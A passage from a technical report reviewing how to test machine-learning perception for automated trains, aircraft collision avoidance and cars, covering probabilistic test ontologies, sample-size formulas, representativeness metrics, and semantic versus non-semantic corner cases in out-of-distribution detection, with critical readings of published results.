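Wiesbrock, an engineer at the Berlin company ITPower Solutions, proposes a "probabilistically extended ontology". An ordinary ontology divides the domain into cells, and Wiesbrock adds a probability to each one. If 3/7 of the animals are dogs and a third of dogs are black, the cell "black dog" gets a probability of 1/7. Testers then draw cells at random according to these probabilities, whereas combinatorial testing selects them to cover combinations of values. They turn each cell into a test by drawing exact values from its ranges. If "fast" means 50 to 150 km/h,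 for example, one test might use 87 km/h.

Ideally, each cell should be small enough that the model is equally likely to fail anywhere within it. Wiesbrock admits that engineers can hardly achieve this systematically, and recommends making the cells as small as possible.

A realistic domain has too many cells to enter each probability by hand. Engineers instead enter marginal distributions, which state how often each value of one attribute occurs regardless of the others. These are fairly easy to find. For example, each season gets 25 per cent, weather services publish how often it rains, and wind speeds in Germany are known to follow a Weibull distribution. Engineers then state how the attributes depend on one another, and an algorithm calculates the joint distribution, which gives the probability of every combination.

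Suppose it is cold 30 per cent of the time and snows 10 per cent of the time. If the two were independent, it would snow in warm weather 7 per cent of the time. The rule that it never snows in warm weather leaves only one possible table:

| | Snow | No snow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Warm | 0% | 70% | 70% |
| Total | 10% | 90% | 100% |

With more values per attribute, many joint distributions usually fit the same totals, so the algorithm needs a way to choose among them. Take temperature and time of day. The engineers draw a curve F(t) that gives a typical temperature for each time t, highest around midday. Among all joint distributions p(T, t) with the right totals, which mathematicians call couplings, the algorithm finds the one that minimises

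Σ |T − F(t)| × p(T, t),

the average distance between the temperature T and the curve. This is an optimal transport problem, from a branch of mathematics that began with moving earth from one place to another at the lowest cost.

Real temperatures scatter around any such curve, so engineers can add noise. The algorithm then weights each combination by exp(−k d²), where d is its distance from the curve in steps and k sets how sharply the weight falls. It rescales the rows and columns of the table until the totals are right again. It stores the result as a Bayesian network, which draws the attributes one at a time, with probabilities that depend on the values already drawn.

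The marginal distributions give little information about how often rare conditions coincide. If two conditions each occur 1 per cent of the time, they could occur together anywhere from never to 1 per cent of the time. If they are independent, they occur together 0.01 per cent of the time. The engineers' choice of curve and noise therefore determines the frequency of a rare combination, and a poor choice could make it wrong by a factor of a hundred. Wiesbrock suggests checking the stated dependencies against recorded data, but few recordings will contain the combination.

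Wiesbrock's main example is an automated train. A stretch of track consists of three to seven sections, each with a length, a curvature and a direction. Urban lines make up 10 per cent of the tracks and freight lines 40 per cent, and a stated dependency makes sharp curves more likely on urban lines than on high-speed ones. He adds weather, signals, stations, forests and two roads that cross the track, each with a car on it.

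For simplicity, the model assumes that the cars and the train move independently. Wiesbrock points out that drivers generally slow down as they approach a crossing. The model can therefore be wrong about how often a car is on the crossing when the train arrives, which is probably the most dangerous combination it contains. More realistic movement would help, but someone would first have to measure how drivers behave at crossings.

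The evidence for the method is still thin. Wiesbrock reports that in earlier experiments on a simple example, even rough probabilities worked much better than combinatorial selection. In the AI-LOK research project, engineers used a rudimentary version of the method to generate simulated tests for a railway object detector. The method has not yet been compared in detail with conventional methods on a concrete system.

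### When testing can stop

If testers draw their cases at random from the target distribution, standard statistics tells them how many they need. Let p₀ be the highest acceptable probability of failure and p the lower one that the developers expect. One of Wiesbrock's formulas is

n ≥ (z₁₋α √(p(1−p)) + z₁₋β √(p₀(1−p₀)))² / (p₀ − p)².

Here α is the chance of rejecting a system that is as good as expected, and β the chance of accepting one that fails with probability p₀. The z values come from the normal distribution and equal 1.645 when α and β are 5 per cent. If the expected failure rate is half the acceptable one, the formula gives:

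| Acceptable failure rate | Tests needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | about 290 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 31,500 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 31.5 million |

The last row corresponds to Wiesbrock's example of a system that must detect 99.9999 per cent of people on the tracks. Each of the 31.5 million tests needs a person on the tracks, so he recommends combining the method with simulation.

The number of images needed also rises steeply when a system is only slightly better than required. The cat and dog classifier has a true accuracy of 90.7 per cent and needs 90, so the testers would need about 18,500 images to be this sure of the result. With 1,000 images in exactly the right proportions, they would measure an accuracy below 90 per cent about one time in five.

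These calculations apply only to the domain as the engineers modelled it. A condition missing from the ontology has a probability of zero, so testers will never draw it, however many tests they run.

### Comparing existing data with a target

Developers often already have a data set and want to know whether its proportions are right. Stefani and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center tried to check this for the data behind two neural networks that help aircraft avoid collisions, one advising on turns and the other on climbs and descents. For each network, they had 1.97 million rows of simulated encounters from earlier experiments, which nobody had designed to be representative.

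One proposed method uses a fixed order of sources to find the target distribution of each parameter. Engineers use representative real-world data if they have it, and otherwise data from a representative simulation. If they have neither, they look for a physical reason to expect a particular distribution, and then turn to expert knowledge or industry standards. If nothing is available, they flag the parameter as undefined. They record the source in every case.

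For their demonstration, Stefani and colleagues relied on expert knowledge and engineering assumptions because gathering real data would have taken too long. Some of these assumptions are well founded. For example, the time left until two aircraft are closest falls steadily during an encounter, so recording at fixed intervals gives a uniform distribution, with roughly the same number of rows for each value. Others are more debatable, such as the assumption that the difference in altitude between the aircraft follows a normal distribution (a bell curve).

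#### Why the chi-squared test fails

The researchers first tried the chi-squared test, a standard way to compare counts with expectations. It divides a parameter's range into bins and computes

χ² = Σ (Oᵢ − n pᵢ)² / (n pᵢ),

where Oᵢ is the number of examples in bin i, pᵢ the target probability of that bin and n the total number of examples. If χ² is above a threshold, the difference is too large to put down to chance, and the data fails.

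χ² grows with n even when the proportions stay the same. Suppose 10 per cent of images should show rain but only 9.9 per cent do. With 10,000 images, χ² is about 0.11, well below the threshold of 3.84. With 1.97 million images, it is about 22, and the data fails because of a deviation that makes no practical difference. In the study, every parameter failed the test, including the time to closest approach, which matched its target almost perfectly.

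The test can also have too little data. *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance (ForMuLA)*, a 2023 report by Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, and the equipment maker Collins Aerospace, used statistical tests to check whether data was representative, with the chi-squared test as the main example. Its case study was a network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in aircraft. According to Stefani and colleagues, the project compared the lengths of different phases of flight with normal target distributions. Some data failed the test even though it looked like a good match, and bins with little or no data made the results less reliable.

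A common rule requires at least five expected examples in each bin. A dataset would need 500,000 examples for a condition that occurs once in 100,000 to have its own bin. Engineers usually merge sparse bins to satisfy the rule, which puts a rare condition in the same bin as more common ones.

#### Divergence and Cramér's V

Stefani and colleagues replaced the test with two measures of how large the difference is. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is

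D = Σ P ln(P/Q),

where P is the target probability of a bin and Q its share of the data. It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and infinite if a bin with a positive target probability contains no data. To avoid infinite values, the researchers give empty bins a share of 0.000001 and then rescale all the shares. Cramér's V is √(χ²/n), which removes the effect of sample size. In the rain example it is 0.003 for both data sets.

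The researchers propose these ranges as engineering guidance, since EASA prescribes no thresholds:

| Rating | Divergence | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | below 0.05 | below 0.10 |
| Good | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.10 to 0.20 |
| Moderate | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.30 |
| Poor | 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.30 to 0.40 |
| Fail | 0.50 or more | 0.40 or more |

A parameter counts as representative only if every bin contains at least one example and both measures are within tolerance, for example "good" or better. Half of the eight parameters met this standard:

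| Network and parameter | Bins filled | Divergence | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb: altitude difference | 89.65% | 1.0382 | 0.1682 |
| Climb: own vertical speed | 64.35% | 1.5507 | 0.2357 |
| Climb: time to closest approach | 100% | 0.0002 | 0.0013 |
| Turn: distance | 100% | 0.0236 | 0.0212 |
| Turn: bearing | 99.41% | 1.1164 | 0.2782 |
| Turn: relative heading | 95.29% | 1.1599 | 0.5563 |
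| Turn: intruder's speed | 100% | 0.0444 | 0.0202 |
| Turn: time to closest approach | 100% | 0.0019 | 0.0060 |

The bearing data fill nearly every bin, but their proportions are badly wrong. For altitude, the mismatch may be partly due to the target distribution. The simulated aircraft were mostly within 500 feet of each other in altitude, while the assumed bell curve spread over 2,800 feet either way. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that realistic encounters cluster at small altitude differences, and suggest replacing the assumed curve with data from air traffic surveillance.

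The two measures disagree sharply on altitude, vertical speed and bearing. The researchers attribute this to empty bins, which increase the divergence, but empty bins can't be the main reason in the case of bearing, where one empty bin out of 100 adds only about 0.09 to the divergence of 1.12.

The published values of V may be too small. For the climb network's time to closest approach, V = 0.0013 and 1.97 million rows give a χ² of at most about 3.3 by the paper's formula. With 100 bins, the test fails only if χ² exceeds about 123, yet the paper reports a clear failure. The paper's discussion describes V as χ² divided by both the sample size and the degrees of freedom. If V was calculated that way, most of the values should be about ten times larger. Altitude, vertical speed and bearing would then fail on both measures, and distance would drop from excellent to moderate.

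#### Right parameters, wrong combinations

Stefani and colleagues check each parameter separately, so their measures can't detect wrong proportions among combinations. In the shuttle's domain from the start of this report, it rains 10 per cent of the time and junctions make up 22 per cent of operation. Suppose the data has these shares:

| | Open road | Junction |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | 68% | 22% |
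| Rain | 10% | 0% |

Rain and junctions can each have exactly the right share of the data, so that the divergence is zero for each attribute, even though the data contains no junctions in rain. Checking only whether each pair appears would reveal this gap, but not a pair that appears far too rarely.

Wiesbrock's model gives target shares for combinations of conditions. To check their data against these targets, developers tag a random sample with the model's cells and compare the shares. Because detailed tagging takes a long time, he suggests merging cells for a rough check, for example by combining light and dark green into green. Rare conditions are the most likely to disappear when cells are merged.

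### A rare condition that is missing altogether

Even a comparison of complete cells has trouble with rare conditions. As a worked example, suppose a condition occurs once in 1,000 and is absent from the data, while all other conditions appear in the right proportions to one another. The missing condition adds 0.001 × ln(0.001/0.000001) = 0.0069 to the divergence. The other conditions are slightly too frequent and subtract 0.0010, which leaves

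D ≈ 0.0069 − 0.0010 = 0.0059.

The divergence is well inside the "excellent" range, which ends at 0.05. Cramér's V is about 0.03, which is also excellent. The result doesn't depend much on the value chosen for empty bins. With a value a million times smaller, the divergence would still be only 0.02.

If a common condition is merely too frequent, such as rain in 30 per cent of the images instead of the intended 20 per cent, the divergence is 0.026, more than four times as high. Both measures give little weight to a missing condition if it is rare. This suits an estimate of average accuracy, because a condition that occurs once in 1,000 can change the average by at most 0.1 percentage points. But the same condition could account for most of the harm, so this weighting is unsuitable for assessing safety.

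Gaps can add up without affecting the rating. If the data lacks 100 conditions that each occur once in 10,000, the system will spend 1 per cent of its operation in those conditions, but the divergence will still be only 0.036.

Requiring every bin to contain an example would catch these gaps, provided each condition has its own bin. This is easy for altitude, because engineers can divide it into 100 equal ranges. But if horses share a bin with all other animals, one example of a dog meets the requirement even if the data contains no horses.

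### Severity against representativeness

Matching the target distribution does not account for severity. Suppose a motorcyclist lies in the road on 1 trip in 100,000, and a kerb presents a risk of minor damage on 1 trip in 100. If hitting the motorcyclist is 1,000 times as severe as hitting the kerb, both conditions contribute equally to risk. Yet 100,000 representative trips would contain about 1,000 such kerbs and one such motorcyclist.

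Developers who collect extra examples of severe conditions get what Abrecht and colleagues call an "adjusted exposure", which makes the data less representative. If they make fallen motorcyclists 10 per cent of their data, the divergence rises to about 0.11 and Cramér's V to about 32, far above the 0.40 at which a parameter fails. Both measures are close to zero if they leave the motorcyclists out altogether, so a developer who aimed only for a good rating would do that.

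The usual practice is to keep separate data sets for separate purposes. A representative test set measures average performance in operation. Additional test sets concentrate on particular conditions and, as Abrecht and colleagues note, don't have to follow the operational distribution. Their example is a set of relevant interactions with pedestrians, since a nearby person is usually more relevant to a vehicle than a distant one.

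There is less agreement about training data. Wiesbrock wants it to match the target distribution too, because unbalanced data can lead to systematic errors. Abrecht and colleagues accept deliberate changes to the mix if developers justify them and check for harmful side effects. Their position seems reasonable, because a representative test set still measures average performance correctly whatever the training mix.

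Additional test sets still need the right proportions of other conditions. If every fallen motorcyclist in the set lies on a dry test track at noon, the failure rate applies only to those conditions. Wiesbrock's model helps because engineers can fix one condition and draw all the others with the probabilities that apply when that condition is present.

He uses the same method to set requirements for groups of people. In his example, a system may miss at most 1 person in 100 million. It misses 1 in 10 billion people with light skin and 2 in 100 million people with dark skin. If the two groups are equally common, the average is almost exactly the limit, even though the system misses people with dark skin twice as often as allowed. Testers therefore have to check each group separately, which takes about 3 billion tests per group by the formula above.

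Developers can combine the results from separate sets into one estimate of risk:

expected harm per trip = Σ (frequency of the condition × failure rate × severity).

Suppose a system is tested on 1,000 images of fallen motorcyclists and misses 20 of them, a failure rate of 2 per cent. If a fallen motorcyclist lies in the road on 1 trip in 100,000, the system will miss one on about 1 trip in 5 million. A test set with conditions in their real proportions would need to cover around 100 million trips to contain 1,000 such examples.

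The frequency has to come from another source, such as fleet records or accident statistics, and for a rare condition the estimate may rest on very few events. If a fleet has recorded only one fallen motorcyclist, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the true frequency runs from about a fortieth of the estimate to more than five times it. Testing the system on more images of motorcyclists would make the estimated failure rate more precise but would not narrow that interval.

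## What separates a semantic from a non-semantic case?

A semantic case has new content, while a non-semantic case has familiar content that looks new to the sensors. Developers can prepare for semantic cases by collecting or simulating the new content, and for non-semantic cases by recording the familiar content under more conditions.

The distinction comes from research on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which tries to recognise inputs unlike a model's training data so that the system can reject them or warn someone.

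### New classes and new appearances

*Generalized ODIN* (Hsu, Shen and colleagues, 2020) divides the differences between training data and later inputs into two kinds. In a semantic shift, the new images belong to classes that the training set doesn't contain, so the training labels Y and the new labels Y′ don't overlap (Y ∩ Y′ = ∅). In a non-semantic shift, the classes stay the same but the images take another form, such as sketches instead of photographs. Many papers call this covariate shift. In the notation of *ImageNet-OOD* (2023), the distribution of inputs P(x) changes while P(y | x), the probability of each label given the input, stays the same.

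Hsu and colleagues then tested which kind is easier to detect. They trained a classifier on photographs of 173 of the 345 classes in DomainNet, a collection of images in several styles. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen unusual image as more unusual than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50 per cent. The simple detector in the table treats an image as unusual if the classifier's highest class probability is low.

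| Test images | Shift | AUROC, simple detector | AUROC, Hsu and colleagues' detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of new classes | Semantic | 75.1% | 69.8% |
| Sketches of familiar classes | Non-semantic | 75.5% | 84.5% |
| Sketches of new classes | Both | 81.8% | 89.1% |
| Quick drawings of familiar classes | Non-semantic | 78.8% | 96.9% |
| Quick drawings of new classes | Both | 80.5% | 97.4% |

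New classes in a familiar style were the hardest to detect, although sketches of familiar classes were almost as hard for the simple detector. This ranking probably depends on the size of each shift. A sketch differs from a photograph much more than a street in light mist differs from the same street in clear air.

According to *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), detectors intended to find new classes often respond mainly to a new appearance. They do well when class and appearance change together, but they can wrongly reject a familiar object that only looks different. A vehicle's detector could, for example, flag cars in the rain as a new class and miss a horse in sunshine.

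Researchers also sort OOD data into "near" and "far", but they define these terms differently. In *COOkeD* (2025), near-OOD data contains new classes with no other change, while far-OOD data also has a strong change in appearance. In *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), the terms describe how similar in meaning the new data is to the training data. Suppose a classifier is trained only on cars and buses, and the same camera then films a zebra on the same street. The zebra is near-OOD under the first definition and far-OOD under the second.

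### Definitions based on the training data

Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, apply the distinction to road vehicles. They object that engineers usually define corner cases by example, often choosing situations that people find difficult, without considering what the training data contains. Their own definitions use only the distribution of that data.

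Let P be this distribution, x a new sensor input, such as a camera image, and y its correct label. The input is a corner case if and only if

P(x, y) ≈ 0,

meaning the combination of input and label has almost no probability in the data. Schmidt and colleagues then define two main kinds:

| Kind | Label | Affected part of the input | Whole input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | P(y) ≈ 0 | P(x_part) ≈ 0 | P(x) > 0 |
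| Non-semantic ("co-variate") | P(y) > 0 | No separate condition | P(x) ≈ 0 |

Their example uses Cityscapes, a collection of street images, mostly from German cities, that contains no aeroplanes and no bad weather. For a model trained on Cityscapes, an aeroplane on a street is a semantic case. The label "aeroplane" never occurs in the data and the aeroplane's pixels are unfamiliar, but the rest of the street looks normal. Fog is a non-semantic case because the cars, people and road all have familiar labels, but the fog alters nearly the whole image.

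A camera almost never records exactly the same pixels twice, so if developers estimated probability by counting exact matches in their data, almost every new image would get a probability of zero. They instead have to estimate how densely the data fills the space around an image and decide how low a density counts as "approximately zero". Schmidt and colleagues set no general threshold.

The conditions for a semantic case also conflict if taken literally. An image can't be more probable than a part of itself, just as rainy nights can't be more common than nights. If the patch containing the aeroplane is extremely improbable, the whole image must be at least as improbable. The condition P(x) > 0 therefore makes sense only if it refers to the image's general appearance, such as its brightness and contrast.

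### An odd car, a misplaced cone and a traffic jam

A three-wheeled car that looks unlike any car in the training data can meet the general definition of a corner case, P(x, y) ≈ 0, without fitting either the semantic or the non-semantic kind. Schmidt and colleagues write that semantic cases include unknown variants of known categories, which should cover this car. But their formula for semantic cases requires a label with almost no probability, and the correct label here, "car", is common. The car isn't clearly a non-semantic case either, because the image as a whole looks ordinary.

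If developers added a separate label for three-wheelers, the car would become a semantic case. Its pixels would be the same, but P(y) would be zero. Adding a class can also have the opposite effect. A horse is a semantic case for a model trained on the 19 standard Cityscapes classes, none of which covers animals. If developers add an "animal" class containing only images of dogs, the horse becomes a non-semantic case, an unusual member of a known class. A model that distinguishes only "obstacle" from "free road" has no unknown classes of obstacle, but it can still fail to detect the horse.

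Labels can also change while the images stay the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) calls this concept shift, where P(x) is constant but P(y | x) changes. For example, a new traffic law might move electric scooters from one class of road user to another.

A traffic cone in the middle of a lane is difficult to classify for a different reason. Cones and lanes are both common, and only the combination is rare. Schmidt and colleagues say that how to classify this case depends on the model. If the model relies on location, a known object in an unusual place acts like an unknown object. If it recognises the cone equally well anywhere, there is no corner case. But their formulas contain no term for the model, so the formulas alone are not enough to classify the case.

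Even a model that recognises the cone can have trouble with it, because the cone is harmless at the roadside and dangerous in the lane. Mu, Chen and Xu (2026), in *LARAD*, argue that anomaly detectors rely too heavily on unfamiliar textures and therefore struggle with familiar objects in the wrong place. They took objects from the backgrounds of Cityscapes images, placed them on the road, and had people remove implausible results. This gave them over 6,000 training images of objects with familiar textures in the wrong position.

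Mu and colleagues' detector achieved the highest average precision, 96.6 per cent, among the methods they compared on a benchmark of real road anomalies. Average precision summarises how many of a detector's alarms are right as it finds more of the anomalies. On a benchmark of small lost objects, the detector scored only 77.8 per cent, against 93.6 for the best competitor. Mu and colleagues attribute this to its reliance on the layout of the scene, which makes it less sensitive to very small, isolated obstacles. Teaching a detector about position may therefore make it worse at finding some kinds of anomaly.

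Whether an unusual number of known objects counts as an anomaly depends on where the system operates. An earlier classification lists a traffic jam as an anomaly because it contains so many vehicles. Schmidt and colleagues point out that the Level 3 automated driving systems sold by BMW and Daimler, which allow the driver to stop watching the road, work only in traffic jams. For those systems, an empty motorway would be more unusual than a traffic jam.

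### What happens when developers add the missing data

By these definitions, a case stops being a corner case once it is added to the training data. Schmidt and colleagues say explicitly that different kinds of weather are no longer corner cases if a model trains on them. The definitions are useful for planning because every corner case corresponds to something developers could collect or imitate. They could use the model to select informative recordings for people to label, or alter existing images to imitate expected disturbances.

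But the definition sets no threshold for how much data is enough. One image of a horse among a million makes P(horse) equal to 0.000001, which is above zero but still approximately zero. The definition also doesn't account for whether the model has learned anything from the added data, so two models trained on the same data have the same corner cases even if one handles fog well and the other badly.

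*Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Averly and Chao, 2023) instead bases the decision to accept or reject an image on whether the deployed classifier f labels it correctly. A detector should accept an image when f(x) = y and reject it when f(x) ≠ y, whatever the reason for the error. It should reject every image of a new class, because the classifier has no correct label to give. It should reject an image of a known class with a new appearance only if the classifier gets it wrong. A robust classifier may recognise most cars in fog, and a detector that rejected all of them would make the system less useful without making it more accurate.

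This is easy to apply in a test, where the correct labels are available, but in operation a detector can only estimate whether the classifier is right. Averly and Chao found no detection method that was best for every kind of error. The simplest method, which rejects images when the classifier's highest class probability is low, was often better than more advanced ones at finding misclassified images of familiar classes.

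Developers can check the training data to see whether they prepared for a condition, and check classification errors to see whether that preparation worked. If a model correctly handles foggy images without having trained on any, the training data has a gap in coverage even though the model doesn't fail.

### Tests with Cityscapes as training data

Schmidt and colleagues tested their approach on two existing segmentation networks, U3HS and Prior2Former. A segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel. These two also give each pixel an uncertainty,

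u = K / Σ κₖ,

where K is the number of classes and κₖ measures the evidence for class k. If every κ is 1, u is 1, and it falls as the evidence grows.

They compared two ways to recognise a non-semantic case. The first averages u over all the pixels. The second estimates density. It averages the network's internal features over the image to get one short list of numbers, then checks how close this list is to those of the training images. They measured closeness either by fitting a mixture of bell curves to the training lists or by taking the distance to the 50th-nearest one. Both measures gave similar results, so the table shows only the mixture. "False alarms" is the share of ordinary images the detector flags when it is set to catch 95 per cent of the unusual ones.

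| Test images | False alarms, density | AUROC, density | AUROC, mean uncertainty (U3HS) | AUROC, mean uncertainty (Prior2Former) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian roads | 0.8% | 99.8% | 9.5% | 70.2% |
| Other German roads (A2D2) | 0.6% | 99.9% | 37.0% | 18.5% |
| Night, snow, rain and fog (ACDC) | 0.3% | 99.9% | 29.5% | 44.9% |
| Cityscapes with added rain | 4.5% | 99.1% | 44.6% | 49.7% |
| Cityscapes with added fog | 64.1% | 84.5% | 50.2% | 66.0% |

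Density estimation was almost perfect on foreign roads and on the mixture of bad weather and night, but weak on artificial fog. The near-perfect results may partly reflect the cameras, because the Indian, A2D2 and ACDC images were taken in different places and with different equipment from the Cityscapes images. A detector could separate them from Cityscapes without using the weather. Artificial fog is a cleaner test of fog alone because it is added to Cityscapes images, leaving the street and the camera unchanged. ACDC also includes real fog, but the study gives no separate result for it.

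Even an excellent false alarm rate can be too high for continuous use. At 20 images per second, a rate of 0.3 per cent means about four false alarms a minute, unless the system combines evidence from successive images.

Average uncertainty did worse than chance in seven of the ten tests. U3HS's score of 9.5 per cent on Indian roads means the network was usually more certain there than on the roads it had trained on. Schmidt and colleagues explain that both networks are sensitive to small unknown objects, and that averaging over the image discards the pattern of uncertainty. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, that high uncertainty isn't the same as being out of distribution, since a network can also be uncertain about a blurred but entirely typical image. They make a similar objection to methods that rely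 on distance between features, so the success of density estimation in these tests may not carry over to others.

Averaging also makes small faults hard to detect. Schmidt and colleagues covered part of each image with a white box to imitate a sensor failure. Density estimation detected boxes perfectly when they covered more than about 12 per cent of the image, but was unreliable when they covered less than 0.7 per cent. A small white box is non-semantic because it adds no new kind of object, but it affects only part of the image, whereas the definition assumes that non-semantic cases affect the whole input.

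### Three strengths of fog

Because the result on fog was weak, Schmidt and colleagues tested three strengths of fog separately. In the standard model of fog, a share exp(−βd) of an object's light reaches a camera d metres away, so a higher β means denser fog. They also measured how well the two networks still segmented the images, using mean intersection over union (mIoU). This divides the overlap between the predicted and true areas of each class by the total area the two cover, then averages the result over the classes.

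| β | Approximate visibility | False alarms | AUROC | mIoU, Prior2Former | mIoU, U3HS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 600 m | 84% | 67.8% | 75.8% | 58.8% |
| 0.01 | 300 m | 45% | 87.2% | 73.6% | 56.2% |
| 0.02 | 150 m | 7% | 98.5% | 68.5% | 51.9% |

The light fog was hard to detect, but the networks segmented scenes in light fog much better than scenes in dense fog. Their scores fell by 2 to 3 percentage points from the lightest fog to the middle strength, and by another 4 to 5 from the middle strength to the densest. Schmidt and colleagues conclude that light fog is a less critical case and barely differs from the training data, so a detector shouldn't be expected to find it.

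This is plausible, but the table has no figures for clear weather, so it can't show how much the lightest fog reduces segmentation accuracy. An average over all pixels can also hide losses that matter for safety. At β = 0.005, only 61 per cent of the light from a pedestrian 100 metres away reaches the camera, while the road just ahead looks almost normal and fills far more of the image. The argument is also partly circular, because if a missed image counts as too ordinary to be a corner case, the detector can never be wrong about fog. Segmentation accuracy provides an independent check, but only at three strengths of one kind of artificial fog.

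### Lost objects in fog

A case can be both semantic and non-semantic, such as an unknown object in fog. But such a case meets neither of the two specific definitions, because the semantic one requires the rest of the image to look ordinary and the non-semantic one requires a familiar label. Schmidt and colleagues therefore treat a combined case separately, as one where P(x) and P(y) are both close to zero.

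To test such cases, they added fog to Lost and Found, an image dataset of obstacles on German streets. The first four rows of the table are for detecting the obstacles pixel by pixel, and the last is for detecting the fog by density estimation.

| Measure | No fog | β = 0.005 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U3HS, average precision | 55.8% | 51.7% | 49.6% | 50.1% |
| U3HS, false alarms | 26.1% | 45.4% | 43.8% | 40.8% |
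| Prior2Former, average precision | 66.6% | 67.6% | 68.2% | 69.6% |
| Prior2Former, false alarms | 16.8% | 16.0% | 15.3% | 17.6% |
| Fog detector, false alarms | – | 92.3% | 84.6% | 47.8% |

For U3HS, even the lightest fog raised the false alarm rate from 26 to 45 per cent, and denser fog did not raise it further. The density estimate mostly failed to detect the lightest fog on Cityscapes. A condition too faint for a monitor to detect can therefore still interfere with the search for unknown objects. Prior2Former was hardly affected, so the effect depends on the network.

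The fog detector also did much worse here than on Cityscapes, giving 48 per cent false alarms in the densest fog instead of 7. The paper doesn't explain the difference. If the ordinary images in this comparison were clear ones from Lost and Found, the detector may have classed them as unusual because it was fitted to Cityscapes.

These are the study's only measurements of semantic detection. Apart from these, Schmidt and colleagues show a few pictures of semantic cases without fog, in which the networks pick out a frisbee and a bear, and cite earlier papers for the evidence.

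### Real anomalies in real weather

Xia, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios*, collected 468 images from the internet to avoid using artificial fog. The images show 48 types of anomaly, including animals and unconventional vehicles, and 218 show adverse conditions such as rain, night, fog or a sandstorm. They report that leading detectors perform markedly worse in these conditions, partly because bad weather makes the detectors mistake ordinary parts of the scene for anomalies.

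This seems to contradict Prior2Former's steady results in artificial fog, but the detectors differ, and real weather does more than reduce contrast. For example, rain makes the road reflect, and darkness adds noise to the image. The internet images isolate the effect of weather less well than adding fog to the same street does, because the bad-weather pictures also show different objects and places from the clear ones. *ClimaOoD* (2025) also criticises the set as too small for a robust evaluation, with an average of only 36 images for each of six adverse conditions.

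Xia and colleagues' rule for labelling anomalies confirms how much depends on the choice of classes. An object counts as an anomaly only if it is outside the 19 Cityscapes classes, is on the road or could move onto it, and is large or heavy enough to affect the vehicle in a collision. A roadside billboard fails the second condition and a small twig fails the third, even if both are new to the model. Xia and colleagues also note that the Lost and Found dataset labels children and bicycles as anomalies, although both appear in the Cityscapes training data. A detector would therefore be penalised for correctly recognising a child as a person.

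### Why a specification can't list every appearance

Fog is a non-semantic case, but an ODD can easily mention it. It might require at least 150 metres of visibility, and developers can then tag and count images by visibility. The difficulty comes from the properties of an image that such descriptions don't specify.

Sicking, Akila and colleagues (2022), in *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems*, represent the space of possible inputs with two axes. The semantic axis stands for properties that people can interpret, such as lighting or the number of road users, and developers can set limits along it. The other axis is non-semantic and therefore impossible to specify. They use "semantic" more broadly than Schmidt and colleagues do, because their semantic axis includes measurable properties such as lighting even when these change only how familiar objects look.

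A high-definition colour image contains about 6.2 million numbers, while even a detailed ODD describes a scene with perhaps a few dozen attributes. Two images can match on all of these attributes and still differ in sensor noise, drops on the lens, compression and the exact pattern of reflections. Developers can add one of these differences, such as drops on the lens, to the ODD and collect data for each of its values, but the ODD would still not specify every shape and position the drops could take, or include the differences nobody has named.

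Developers therefore can't use a list of attributes to check coverage along the non-semantic axis. In the diagram by Sicking and colleagues, the examples that developers choose have definite positions on the semantic axis but random positions on the non-semantic one. Developers can record many real situations. They can also search for inputs where the model's uncertainty estimate is poor, and this search needs no semantic description.

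An input can satisfy every written limit of the ODD and still be unfamiliar to the model. Hodge and colleagues illustrate this with traffic signs. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD of a vehicle built for Europe, so engineers can at least exclude it in writing. A rare European sign is inside the ODD, but the model may not have learned it if only a few training images contain it. A monitor that checks only location, road type and weather will not detect the problem.

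## Why does a case get harder or easier when it is described at another level?

Whether a rare European traffic sign is new to a system depends on how someone describes the sign. The training data may contain 10,000 traffic signs, of which three are of this type and none was photographed from this angle at dusk. Abrecht and colleagues point out that "case" can mean a whole driving situation or a change in one patch of an image. The same event can therefore be common at one level of abstraction and new at another.

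### One mattress, four descriptions

Suppose an automated car comes upon a mattress that has fallen off a roof rack. It is dusk, there is light fog, and a van hides half of the mattress. Engineers could describe this event in at least four ways. The illustrative frequencies below assume that 1 obstacle in 50 is a mattress, and that 10 per cent of mattresses are encountered at dusk, 2 per cent in light fog and 5 per cent half hidden by a van, all independently.

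| Description | Frequency | Expected number in 1 million recorded trips |
|---|---|---|
| An obstacle in the lane | 1 in 1,000 trips | 1,000 |
| A mattress in the lane | 1 in 50,000 trips | 20 |
| A mattress at dusk, in light fog, with a van hiding half of it | 1 in 500 million trips | 0.002 |
| The exact array of pixels | Practically never | 0 |

Each description covers only some of the cases covered by the one above it, so the frequency can only fall. The meaning of "unseen" also changes as the descriptions get narrower. If a million trips contained no obstacles, something would be wrong with the recordings. If they contained obstacles but no mattress, the data would be missing one kind of object, which developers could add by filming a mattress on a road.

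The absence of the third description is much less informative, because almost any description this detailed is missing from almost any data set. The same recordings probably also lack a red hatchback at dusk, in light fog, half hidden by a van, and nobody would worry about that. The concern is whether a model that has learned about mattresses, dusk, fog and partly visible objects separately can handle them together.

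At the level of pixels, every image is new, so an image of an empty road is as new as the image of the mattress. Whether an image counts as unusual then depends on how developers measure its distance from the recorded images.

### Functional, logical and concrete scenarios

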